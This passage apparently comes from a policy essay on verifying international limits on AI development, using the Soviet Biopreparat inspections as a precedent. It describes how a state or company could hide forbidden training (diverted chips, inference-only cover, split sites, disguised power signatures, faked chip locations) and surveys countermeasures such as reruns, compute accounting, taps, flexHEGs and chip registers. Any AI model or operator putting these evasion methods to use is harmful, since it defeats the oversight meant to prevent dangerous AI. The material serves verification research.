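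Several restrictions made the question harder to answer. The military sites stayed closed, although Kelly believed Biopreparat was only the outer part of the programme, with the military part behind it. The two sides defined a site by its legal boundaries, so inspectors at Berdsk and Omutninsk would have had to give up a visit elsewhere to fully explore suspicious facilities next door. Russia also never gave the full account of its past work that inspectors needed to judge what they saw.

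Russia insisted on return visits, which showed a drawback of integration. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company. Even so, the American industry's reaction helped turn the United States against a draft verification protocol for the whole convention, which the United States rejected in July 2001. The talks with Russia had already ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which nobody answered.

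Kelly belonged to one of the accusing sides, and the reports on the visits were still classified when he wrote. His account nonetheless suggests that the inspections relied heavily on insiders. The visitors used Pasechnik's information to decide where to go in 1991, and they could compare their hosts' explanations with intelligence. But Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention came into force. A controller with very capable AI might finish an irreversible project long before an insider like Pasechnik decided to speak.

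### Forbidden work mixed into permitted computing

No inspector has yet searched an AI developer for breaches of such a pledge, so any account of how a controller might hide forbidden AI work is inferred from cases like Biopreparat and from the way developers work. A controller could mix forbidden work into permitted computing, split it into parts that look harmless, spread it over many sites, carry out a lawful project with a hidden purpose, or combine these methods.

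Mixing forbidden training with permitted work would take only a small share of a large data centre's chips. Suppose an operator declares that 100,000 H100 chips are running a chatbot but diverts 5% of them to training. At 40% of their maximum speed, those 5,000 chips would perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would allow, in under six days. Customers might never notice, and electricity use might not reveal the diversion because the chips draw power for either job.

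The remaining evidence is in the accounts. The chips have a limited capacity each month, and customers' requests, internal tests, maintenance and idle time should account for all of it. British experts proposed a similar approach for nuclear power in 1955, when they concluded that only inspection and accounting could stop countries from diverting fuel to weapons. But accounts that balance only to within 5% would not reveal the diversion in this example. Inspectors could also sample workloads to check whether the chips had done the work that the operator declared.

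### How reinforcement learning blurs training and inference

A simpler rule would allow a data centre to run inference but not to train models. Reinforcement learning, a common way of improving a model after its initial training, makes that rule less useful. In initial training, the model learns from a fixed collection of text by predicting the next piece of a passage. The training program improves the model's predictions by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

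In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data. It attempts a problem, such as a math or programming task, many times, and another program scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It sends the new weights back to the chips that generate the attempts, and the cycle repeats. Generating an attempt is inference, the same kind of calculation that chips do to answer a customer's question.

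Generating attempts can make up most of the computation in a training program that learns from them. As a rough rule, a simple model with *N* weights uses about 2*N* FLOP to generate one token (a short piece of text) and about 6*N* to learn from one. If the program learns from every attempt, generation accounts for 25% of the operations (2*N* of every 8*N*). If it generates ten attempts of equal length for each one it learns from, generation accounts for 77% (20*N* of every 26*N*). Generation usually takes an even larger share of the chips' time, because they work less efficiently when they produce text one token after another.

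An "inference-only" data centre could do most of the computing for a forbidden training run by generating the output used for training, while a smaller hidden site adjusted the weights. The data centre's declaration would still be true. A limit on training FLOP would also miss the generation, unless it counted generation as training whenever somebody used the output to change a model. An inspector cannot learn from the calculation alone whether the output will be used that way.

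Some signs of training would remain. The model's attempts at problems would stay with the developer instead of going to customers, the chips generating them would repeatedly receive new weights, and the same problems would recur alongside scores for the attempts. These signs are not proof, because honest developers also test their models repeatedly, and a programming assistant may try several solutions before showing one to a customer. If inspectors confirmed that a data centre's weights had not changed for a month, they would know that nobody had updated that copy of the model, but its output could still have been used to train a different model elsewhere.

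### Work split into innocent parts

If a forbidden project were divided among teams, one might improve mathematical reasoning, another might make training cheaper, and a third might automate experiments. Each would have a good commercial reason for its work, and only the people who combined the results would know the project's purpose.

Limits on computing would not reliably expose such a project. Responding to the objection that countries would cheat on its proposed agreement, MIRI cites early research on how much computing recent AI innovations needed. About two-thirds required less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments. By that measure, even thorough controls on chips would block only about a third of such innovations. MIRI warns that these findings have many caveats, and that developers often have to test a small-scale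 innovation on a much larger run before they can rely on it.

Evidence is most likely to appear in the large test, because inspectors would check any run above 10^22 FLOP against MIRI's list of approved methods. An unapproved method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research in secret. A controller could avoid this check by testing on undeclared chips. An agreement would also have to count successive runs on the same model together, since a hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP add up to 10^24 FLOP.

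Inspectors could also track what leading researchers are working on. The MIRI post's self-described gut estimate is that progress in advanced AI algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on them. If that is roughly right, inspectors could learn a lot by finding out what those 500 people were doing, though this evidence will lose value as AI systems take over more of the research. MIRI's definition of restricted research is also still too vague to apply, so an inspector could read every team's notes without being able to tell which team had broken the rules.

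### Work spread over many sites

The same MIRI post guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its agreement, while acknowledging that nobody knows the true number. Running together at 40% of their maximum speed, without further losses, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Split into groups of 16, they would occupy 625 sites. Linking the groups would break MIRI's limit, but an inspector visiting any one site would find a permitted number of chips.

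How well a developer could hide a training run by splitting it among distant sites depends on whether those sites can train one model efficiently. Harack and colleagues assume that they will be able to, with little loss, which means that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They call this assumption pessimistic and adopted it so that their proposals would still work if it came true.

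Spreading the work across many sites makes power measurements and satellite images less useful, since each site can look like a small business. But the sites have to exchange results, so network records may show regular traffic between places with no ordinary reason to communicate. Investigators may also be able to trace payments for chips, rent and electricity to one source. More sites usually mean more staff, any of whom might report the project.

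Borders would help a controller hide such a project. The visits under the 1992 agreement never reached sites in the other former Soviet republics, including a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan that could make large quantities of anthrax. A controller could rent computing in a country that had not signed the pledge, and without that country's help, inspectors might then be able to reach only the controller's financial records.

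### A hidden purpose in a lawful project

In the last kind of cover, every part of the project is permitted and only the purpose is secret. A government might automate its police, intending to make them loyal to one person. A company might build an asteroid mine and plan to turn it into a factory that copies itself. Berdsk and Omutninsk were similar, as ordinary factories ready for another use. Inspectors may find nothing forbidden until the owner switches to the secret purpose, and a fast switch gives the other parties little time to act.

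The best physical evidence is a feature that the stated purpose does not explain, like the unnecessary containment that inspectors found at the Russian sites. In the automated police force, this might be a way to give orders that bypasses the courts and the normal chain of command. In the mine, it might be far more toolmaking machinery than the work requires. Inspectors could ask the owner to remove the feature, and the owner should lose little by agreeing if the stated purpose is true. Refusal would justify suspicion but would not be proof, because the owner may have an honest reason or a trade secret to protect. Plans, instructions to AI systems and testimony from staff could reveal the purpose more directly.

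An innocent project can also be mistaken for a forbidden one. In the late 1990s American intelligence concluded that an underground site at Kumchang-ni in North Korea was part of a nuclear programme. VERTIC's yearbook reports that American inspectors went there twice and found nothing wrong. Visits could settle that case because the suspicion was about what the tunnels contained, but a visit to an ordinary factory could not show what its owners meant to do with it later.

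The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial remedy. Like the biological convention, it defines forbidden weapons by their purpose, but it also lists particular chemicals and sets quantities above which verification measures apply. Inspectors can check a stock against those lists without knowing what its owner intends. An agreement on AI or space could likewise restrict how quickly a lawful project can become a forbidden one. The space pledge's limit on local manufacture would do this for the asteroid mine.

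## Checking what declared data centres are used for

A data centre that diverts one chip in twenty to forbidden training can look much like one that does not, so a verifier needs the operator's records of what each chip did and a way to check that they are true. Researchers have proposed a procedure in which the operator records its computations, commits to the records so that it cannot alter them later, and declares what each computation was. The verifier reruns a random sample, then compares the declared work with the total time the chips were available. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this procedure on single chips and small models, but the rest exists only as designs, and no government has used it on another's data centres.

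### From a record to a rerun

Suppose an operator training a model saves the training data in the order the model received them, the settings, the random seed (a number that fixes every random choice in the program), and a copy of the weights every few hours. Anyone with these files and similar chips can start from one copy of the weights, feed in the next batches of data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. For inference, the operator saves the requests, the answers, and enough of the settings to generate the answers again.

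The operator then computes a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The operator sends the hashes to the verifier immediately and keeps the files. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the model, but the verifier can use them to tell whether the operator has changed any file it later asks for.

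The operator also declares which chips ran each job, when they ran it, and what the job was. The verifier chooses segments at random only after this declaration, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could prepare honest records for those segments alone. The operator brings the files for the chosen segments to a data centre that both sides trust, where the verifier checks them against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. The operator has to explain any mismatch, though a mismatch doesn't prove that the operator cheated.

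### Snapshots from inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed most of this procedure as a way for governments to detect large forbidden training runs. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights. The first evidence would come from the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, which would interrupt the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and save a snapshot of those weights along with its hash. If the moments were predictable, an operator could load harmless weights just beforehand. For every snapshot, the operator would have to supply a training record that leads to those weights. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so it should be very hard to invent a false record that leads to exactly the same ones.

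An operator could try to hide the snapshots, so inspectors would also examine randomly chosen chips. They would check the serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. They need to find only one incriminating snapshot, and a large run leaves such snapshots on many chips.

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run that spreads 10^24 FLOP over a year needs about 32 chips running at full speed, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.032% chance of being one of them. If it is, there is a 95% chance that it saved a snapshot in the past thirty days. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to check about ln(0.1)/ln(1 − 0.00032 × 0.95), or 7,600 chips a year. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP at the same site would use far more chips, so inspecting 60 a year would be enough. These figures apply to runs that continue to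 twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the limit shows nothing forbidden. To catch a run earlier, the verifier has to set a lower threshold and inspect more chips.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed to watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021 to check nuclear sites.

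Shavit's scheme depends on telling a true training record from a forged one, a problem he left unsolved. The scheme borrows from proof-of-learning, a method for showing who trained a model, but other researchers had already fooled that method. A state hiding a forbidden run would be a harder opponent than those researchers, since it would have the true record to work from and might spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit suggested that operators commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot know which weights the snapshots will capture. This does not work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist until training is under way.

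### Reruns that do not quite match

Rerunning a computation may give a slightly different answer even when no one has cheated. Computers round their results, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and in training each small difference affects every later step.

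The simplest remedy is to accept any result close enough to the recorded one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this by dividing training and inference into blocks, with the service provider recording hashes at the boundaries. A customer can then recompute chosen blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's owner. The blocks are independent, so several machines can check them at once. But any tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also lets a little cheating go undetected. *OVIG* (2026) points out that many earlier tests reduced a whole stretch of training to one number, the distance between two sets of weights. It instead compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and sets its tolerance from the differences between honest reruns.

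Another remedy is to remove the differences. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of Nvidia's AI chips on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor can repeat a calculation exactly without owning the same chip. A cheat could then no longer pass off a false result as a rounding difference. *Hawkeye* covers matrix multiplication, a basic operation, but a verifier would still need to reproduce the rest of a large training program.

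Reruns also take less work than they used to. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of its training. They report that this added very little work for the trainer in tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. They aim to let scientists trust each other's published results. A researcher who exaggerates a result is a much weaker opponent than a government hiding a weapon, so the tests are better evidence of how much work the method adds than of how secure it is. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies a way to choose which parts of a fine-tuning run to repeat, using training-step rankings that the operator has sealed in advance. Its auditor sees the model's state, which a government protecting its best model would not allow.

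### How many reruns are enough

If a fraction *q* of the segments is false, one random rerun misses the false segments with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* reruns find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 reruns find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of finding one in 300 reruns | Chance in 3,200 reruns | Reruns needed for 95% |
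|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 29,956 |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and notes that the number of checks does not depend on how much data a site handles. That is true when the percentage of false records is fixed, but a pledge forbids a fixed amount of work. At 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s need only 0.1% of a year's chip time to perform 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, above the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Three hundred reruns would probably miss it. At a site ten times as large, the same run would be 0.01% of the work, and the verifier would need ten times as many reruns for the same confidence.

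The calculation assumes that the segments represent equal amounts of chip time, that the operator cannot predict which ones will be rerun, and that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun exposed only half of the false segments, the chance that 300 reruns would catch a record in which 1% of segments are false would fall from 95% to 78%. Reruns can also fail to match true segments. If this happened for 1% of them, 300 reruns of an honest record would produce three mismatches on average, and inspectors would have to investigate them all.

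The sum also assumes that the list of segments is complete. Random reruns test only the records that the operator has declared, so they can't detect undeclared work. A matching rerun also doesn't prove that the declared chips did the job, because the operator could have declared the same run twice, on different chips.

### Adding up the chip time

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to close this gap, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. They then work out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation. This method requires the operator to account for all the time its chips were available, whereas Shavit's inspectors look for traces of a forbidden run.

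For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If the verifier can account for 96% of them as checked work or confirmed idleness, the other 288,000 chip-hours could perform 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of maximum speed. This is too little for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, but four times what MIRI's draft would allow for further training of an existing model. Three such months would add up to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier has to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours from month to month.

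An operator could also hide work by exaggerating how much computing a declared job needs. If it declares a million chip-hours for a job that a better program could finish in 800,000, it could use the other 200,000 for undeclared work, and a rerun of the declared calculation would still give the declared result. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast the job could have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey of verification methods by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (July 2025), lists this as an unsolved problem.

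Companies that rent out chips could start with simpler accounts, since they already keep billing records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they estimate each customer's computation by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed used, the seconds of use and the number of chips. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for thirty days and uses 40% of their peak speed would use 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000, or about 10^24 FLOP. The providers would report each customer's total to the American export-control agency or an accredited auditor twice a year. They would also have to share information with each other, or a customer could hide a large run by splitting it among several of them. These reports would suit a government monitoring private customers, but they would be poor evidence about the government's own projects, because the provider compiling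 the figures might be working for it.

### Security features in the chips

Baker and colleagues set out six "layers" of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. Three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. The other three are technical, and use features built into the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure physical effects such as power use. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but expect that a determined state could get round the technical ones until researchers have made much more progress. Their working paper draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews.

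| Method | What it observes or controls | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The software a chip starts with, the program it runs and traces of its memory | Some features are already common, but they are not yet secure against states |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Detailed design for a device at the edge of a data centre |
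| Bandwidth limits | How much data a group of chips can exchange with others | Proposed, probably with small changes to existing equipment |
| Power and current sensors | The electricity that a chip or building uses | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A chip's instructions and data transfers | Technical designs |

Secure boot and confidential computing already exist in some form. Secure boot makes a chip start only with software that an approved party has signed. Nvidia used a similar method to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Confidential computing hides a program's data from the owner of the machine and can produce a signed statement of which program is running. A chip with both features could keep a log of its work that its owner could not edit. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin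 of error, because the record would come from the chip that does the calculation.

The owner also holds the chip and has unlimited time and equipment to attack it. A state that extracted the chip's secret key could sign false logs. The chipmaker might have built in a hidden way to turn the logging off, which matters if the chipmaker is based in the country under inspection. When Shavit wrote in 2023, hundreds of thousands of AI chips without the necessary features were already in use.

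*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes a system that proves which operations a machine-learning program carried out inside a confidential virtual machine, a protected software copy of a computer. Its policy checks rely on components its designers have verified mathematically. But *OVIG* warns that recent attacks on AI workloads in trusted hardware make such proofs an "incomplete trust boundary".

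Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem of the untrusted chip because they need no special hardware. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly, without revealing the data. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American policy institute IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. They also prove only that the declared calculation took place, and the chips may have done other work as well.

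### Devices attached to the network

A network tap copies or records the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one for the boundary of a whole data centre. It would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and the operator would store the data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random, ask for the matching data, and have the corresponding computation rerun.

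An operator could try to hide messages in the traffic. Each packet (a small unit of network data) has fields that the sender can fill almost freely, and the intervals between packets can also carry a code. The device would therefore replace these fields with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate, and change the intervals before sending the packets on. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let the operator see every signal that reaches the verifier and confirm that only hashes were leaving.

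Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for a device that monitors a data centre's cables, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody yet knows how well it would withstand an attack. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only stop an operator from sending out the results of hidden work through the monitored cables, and would not detect the work itself. Guards would still have to look for secret radios and for people carrying storage drives, and messages hidden in customers' requests could still get in. Taps between the chips, which Baker and colleagues also discuss, would capture the data that chips must exchange during training, but no one has yet shown how to use those data to confirm that a cluster ran only its declared work.

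Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips would be simpler than analysing the data. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry answers to customers, which are small, but would slow down training across groups, because chips that train a model together must exchange large sets of numbers. Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, so that its outside connection must carry 400 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take almost six days. The limit would also slow reinforcement learning that depends on frequently sending new weights to the group.

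The size of the margin depends on how answers are formatted and how far updates are compressed. The usual format for streaming chatbot answers adds about 200 bytes to each token, according to Cankaya and colleagues, so a limit that accommodated it would be about fifty times looser. An operator could also compress the updates, and a thousandfold reduction would cut the six days to about eight minutes even at the stricter limit. The parties would have to tighten the limit as methods for training across distant sites improved.

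### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, a "flexHEG". It would put a second processor next to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure designed to resist tampering. This guarantee processor would monitor the chip's activity and check it against agreed rules. It might count FLOP, limit the size of a dataset, or save evidence for a later audit. The two sides could change the rules without replacing the chip. In one version, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), data travelling to and from the chip pass through the processor, which also does the job of the chip's network controller.

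The guarantee processor does far less computing than the chip it monitors, so engineers could make it simpler and easier to inspect. But the enclosure must withstand an owner who can cut, freeze or X-ray it in private. A mistake in the processor's design could also affect every chip that uses it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules".

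Some versions could also shut down a chip used to break the rules. This would stop a forbidden run faster than any inspector could, but whoever controlled the shutdown could disable a rival's data centres to help seize power, which the pledge is meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Recognising training from its electric current

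An outside sensor avoids some of the problems with chips, because the operator cannot rewrite its readings in software. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) put a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples from seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. A classifier then distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable because the current dropped briefly when the program updated the weights.

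The researchers then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which changed only a small set of added weights and mixed these updates with decoy inference, was caught 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule that looked for the drop in current raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time, and either would increase the risk of discovery.

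Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a stricter test that is better suited to declared work. The verifier first records the current while the chip does its permitted jobs, then treats anything different as suspicious, so it does not need to guess how a cheat will disguise training. On one H200 running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, whatever the disguise. It also found all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for 100,000 separately monitored chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips.

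The reference recording is the monitor's main weakness. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one type of hidden training. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made, repeat it on different days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. Kimpson did not test the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with, or an operator who adapts to the detector.

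Nobody has shown that these results carry over to a large data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power use of a whole site and estimates what it would cost an operator to conceal training. In the simulation, the researchers detected training hidden in declared inference, but this result depends on how realistically they modelled the site.

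### How much work a power meter can miss

A verifier would also like to check declared computing against electricity use, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy used per operation varies too much for this check to work alone. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, an operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. Hidden operations in an 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

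An operator can exploit this by choosing declared work that needs little energy and putting the energy saved towards hidden work. The energy saved on each declared operation is enough for (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or about 2.1, hidden ones. Variation in the chip's idle power can hide further work equal to 26% of its capacity. If declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the energy limit on hidden work is 2.14*h* + 0.26. The hidden work must also fit in the remaining time, which allows up to 2(1 − *h*) because the 8-bit format runs twice as fast. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when *h* is 0.42. The meter therefore cannot rule out up to 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the whole chip could have performed in the declared format.

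The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that assumes everything favours the cheat. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of an honest run while hiding work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. They then calculated how far extra information could lower the limit.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the last | Most hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of capacity |
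|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads tested in the laboratory | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Reruns help greatly, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. Otherwise the ceiling stays at about 1, and there is not yet a reliable way to measure the speed from outside. The last two rows depend on assumptions about how the operator cheats, which a clever operator might violate. Even 0.059 is a large gap. Across a site of 100,000 chips, it would be equivalent to 5,900 chips, more than enough to reach 10^24 FLOP within a week, though Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that the figure applies across a whole site.

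Power readings therefore need support from other evidence, and several layers of evidence should be harder to defeat than any one alone. But the layers are less independent than they appear, because network taps and power sensors would both rely on a jointly trusted data centre for the reruns. An operator that corrupted that data centre could undermine both.

### A true record with an unknown purpose

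If all of these checks succeed, the verifier knows which models the operator trained and on what data, and that no significant chip time is unaccounted for. It still does not know what the operator will do with the models. The same model can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one, and rerunning the training would produce exactly the same weights in either case.

A verified training record can still help narrow down what a model is for. Inspectors could test the final model's abilities or search its training data for particular material. If a government trained a model to direct its police, inspectors might find examples that reward the model for obeying one official over the courts, which would be strong evidence of a forbidden purpose. They would find no such examples if the official planned instead to give the finished model unlawful orders later.

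At that stage, inference records could help check one claim in the space pledge, that the controller had given no AI system instructions to prepare a breach. Reruns and accounting could show that a log of instructions was genuine and nearly complete, which would make a search of it informative. But someone planning a lunar research base and someone planning a factory that copies itself could make identical requests for compact machine tool designs. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish showing that a party followed a technical rule from showing that the rule achieves its aim, which needs a separate analysis.

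The operator could also run the model somewhere else. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Shavit warns that someone could copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer chips, which the scheme does not monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few highly secure, closely monitored data centres. For a pledge about the use of AI, that protection would have to be in place before training finished, because no later inspection of the data centre could show how many copies had left.

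## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A controller could pass every check at its declared data centres and still do the forbidden work on chips that it never reported. The other parties could track chips from the factory to see which ones never reach a declared site, or search for the buildings that hold the undeclared ones. Governments and researchers already do some of this to enforce export controls or to study the AI industry, but nobody has yet used it to verify an international pledge about AI.

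Searching for buildings is the weaker method. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the proposed measures concern chips the verifier already knows about. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first measure to fail as violations require less computing. Inspectors can watch a small declared site as closely as a large one, but a smaller hidden site is harder to find because more buildings look like it.

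### Following chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips come from very few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip and follow it through testing, packaging, shipping and installation in a declared data centre. MIRI suggests they also use cameras and count components at each stage, so nobody could write off good chips as defective. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of making frontier chips today would be too large and complex to hide.

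*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its highest grade for technical readiness to tracking shipments and inspecting data centres. This means that no technological hurdle remains, though governments would still have to agree to do it. The paper gives its lowest grade to chips that report their own location. Such a chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would set a maximum distance between the chip and each server. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways and cannot go faster than light. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

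A register of chips can in principle expose a site of any size, because it does not depend on what the building looks like. But even a register that was 99.95% complete would miss about 10,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. However, a known owner can also hide chips, especially a company acting for its government, and Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15% of all frontier AI chips.

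Inspectors can check the register by physically counting chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors look for AI chips in parts of a declared data centre that supposedly contain none. They could also visit warehouses that store chips, to check that nobody has turned them into data centres. Counting can reveal even a single chip, but only in rooms that inspectors know about and may enter.

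### Chips that went missing before tracking began

Any register would be incomplete from the start, because millions of chips already exist that no inspector has tracked. Smuggling into China, where the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, gives some idea of the size of the gap. A working paper by Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance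 for undetected smuggling.

Public records can reveal some of this trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips, or fewer after allowing for the rest of each server. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but this isn't proof, because two customs services can record the same shipment differently. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data and Chinese government and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. This kind of tracing works best when at least one side of a deal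 keeps accurate records.

Chips smuggled into China may not be hidden from its government, which could find and declare many of them if it signed a pledge. But the other parties would have trouble checking that declaration, because the sales records end with a false buyer. The government could hold back 10,000 H100-equivalents by leaving out only 1.5% of the smuggled total on Epoch AI's median estimate, or 3.4% on its lowest.

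### What satellites and heat images show

Satellites are the best-known of the national technical means, a state's own methods of remote observation. Researchers without a government's resources have already used satellite images to find AI data centres. Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Large sites can usually be identified by their cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and permits help to confirm their size. These methods may not reveal who uses the chips, because AI companies sometimes rent them under secret deals.

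The cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as a site shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures, assuming about one kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else the same equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly on far larger buildings |
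| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
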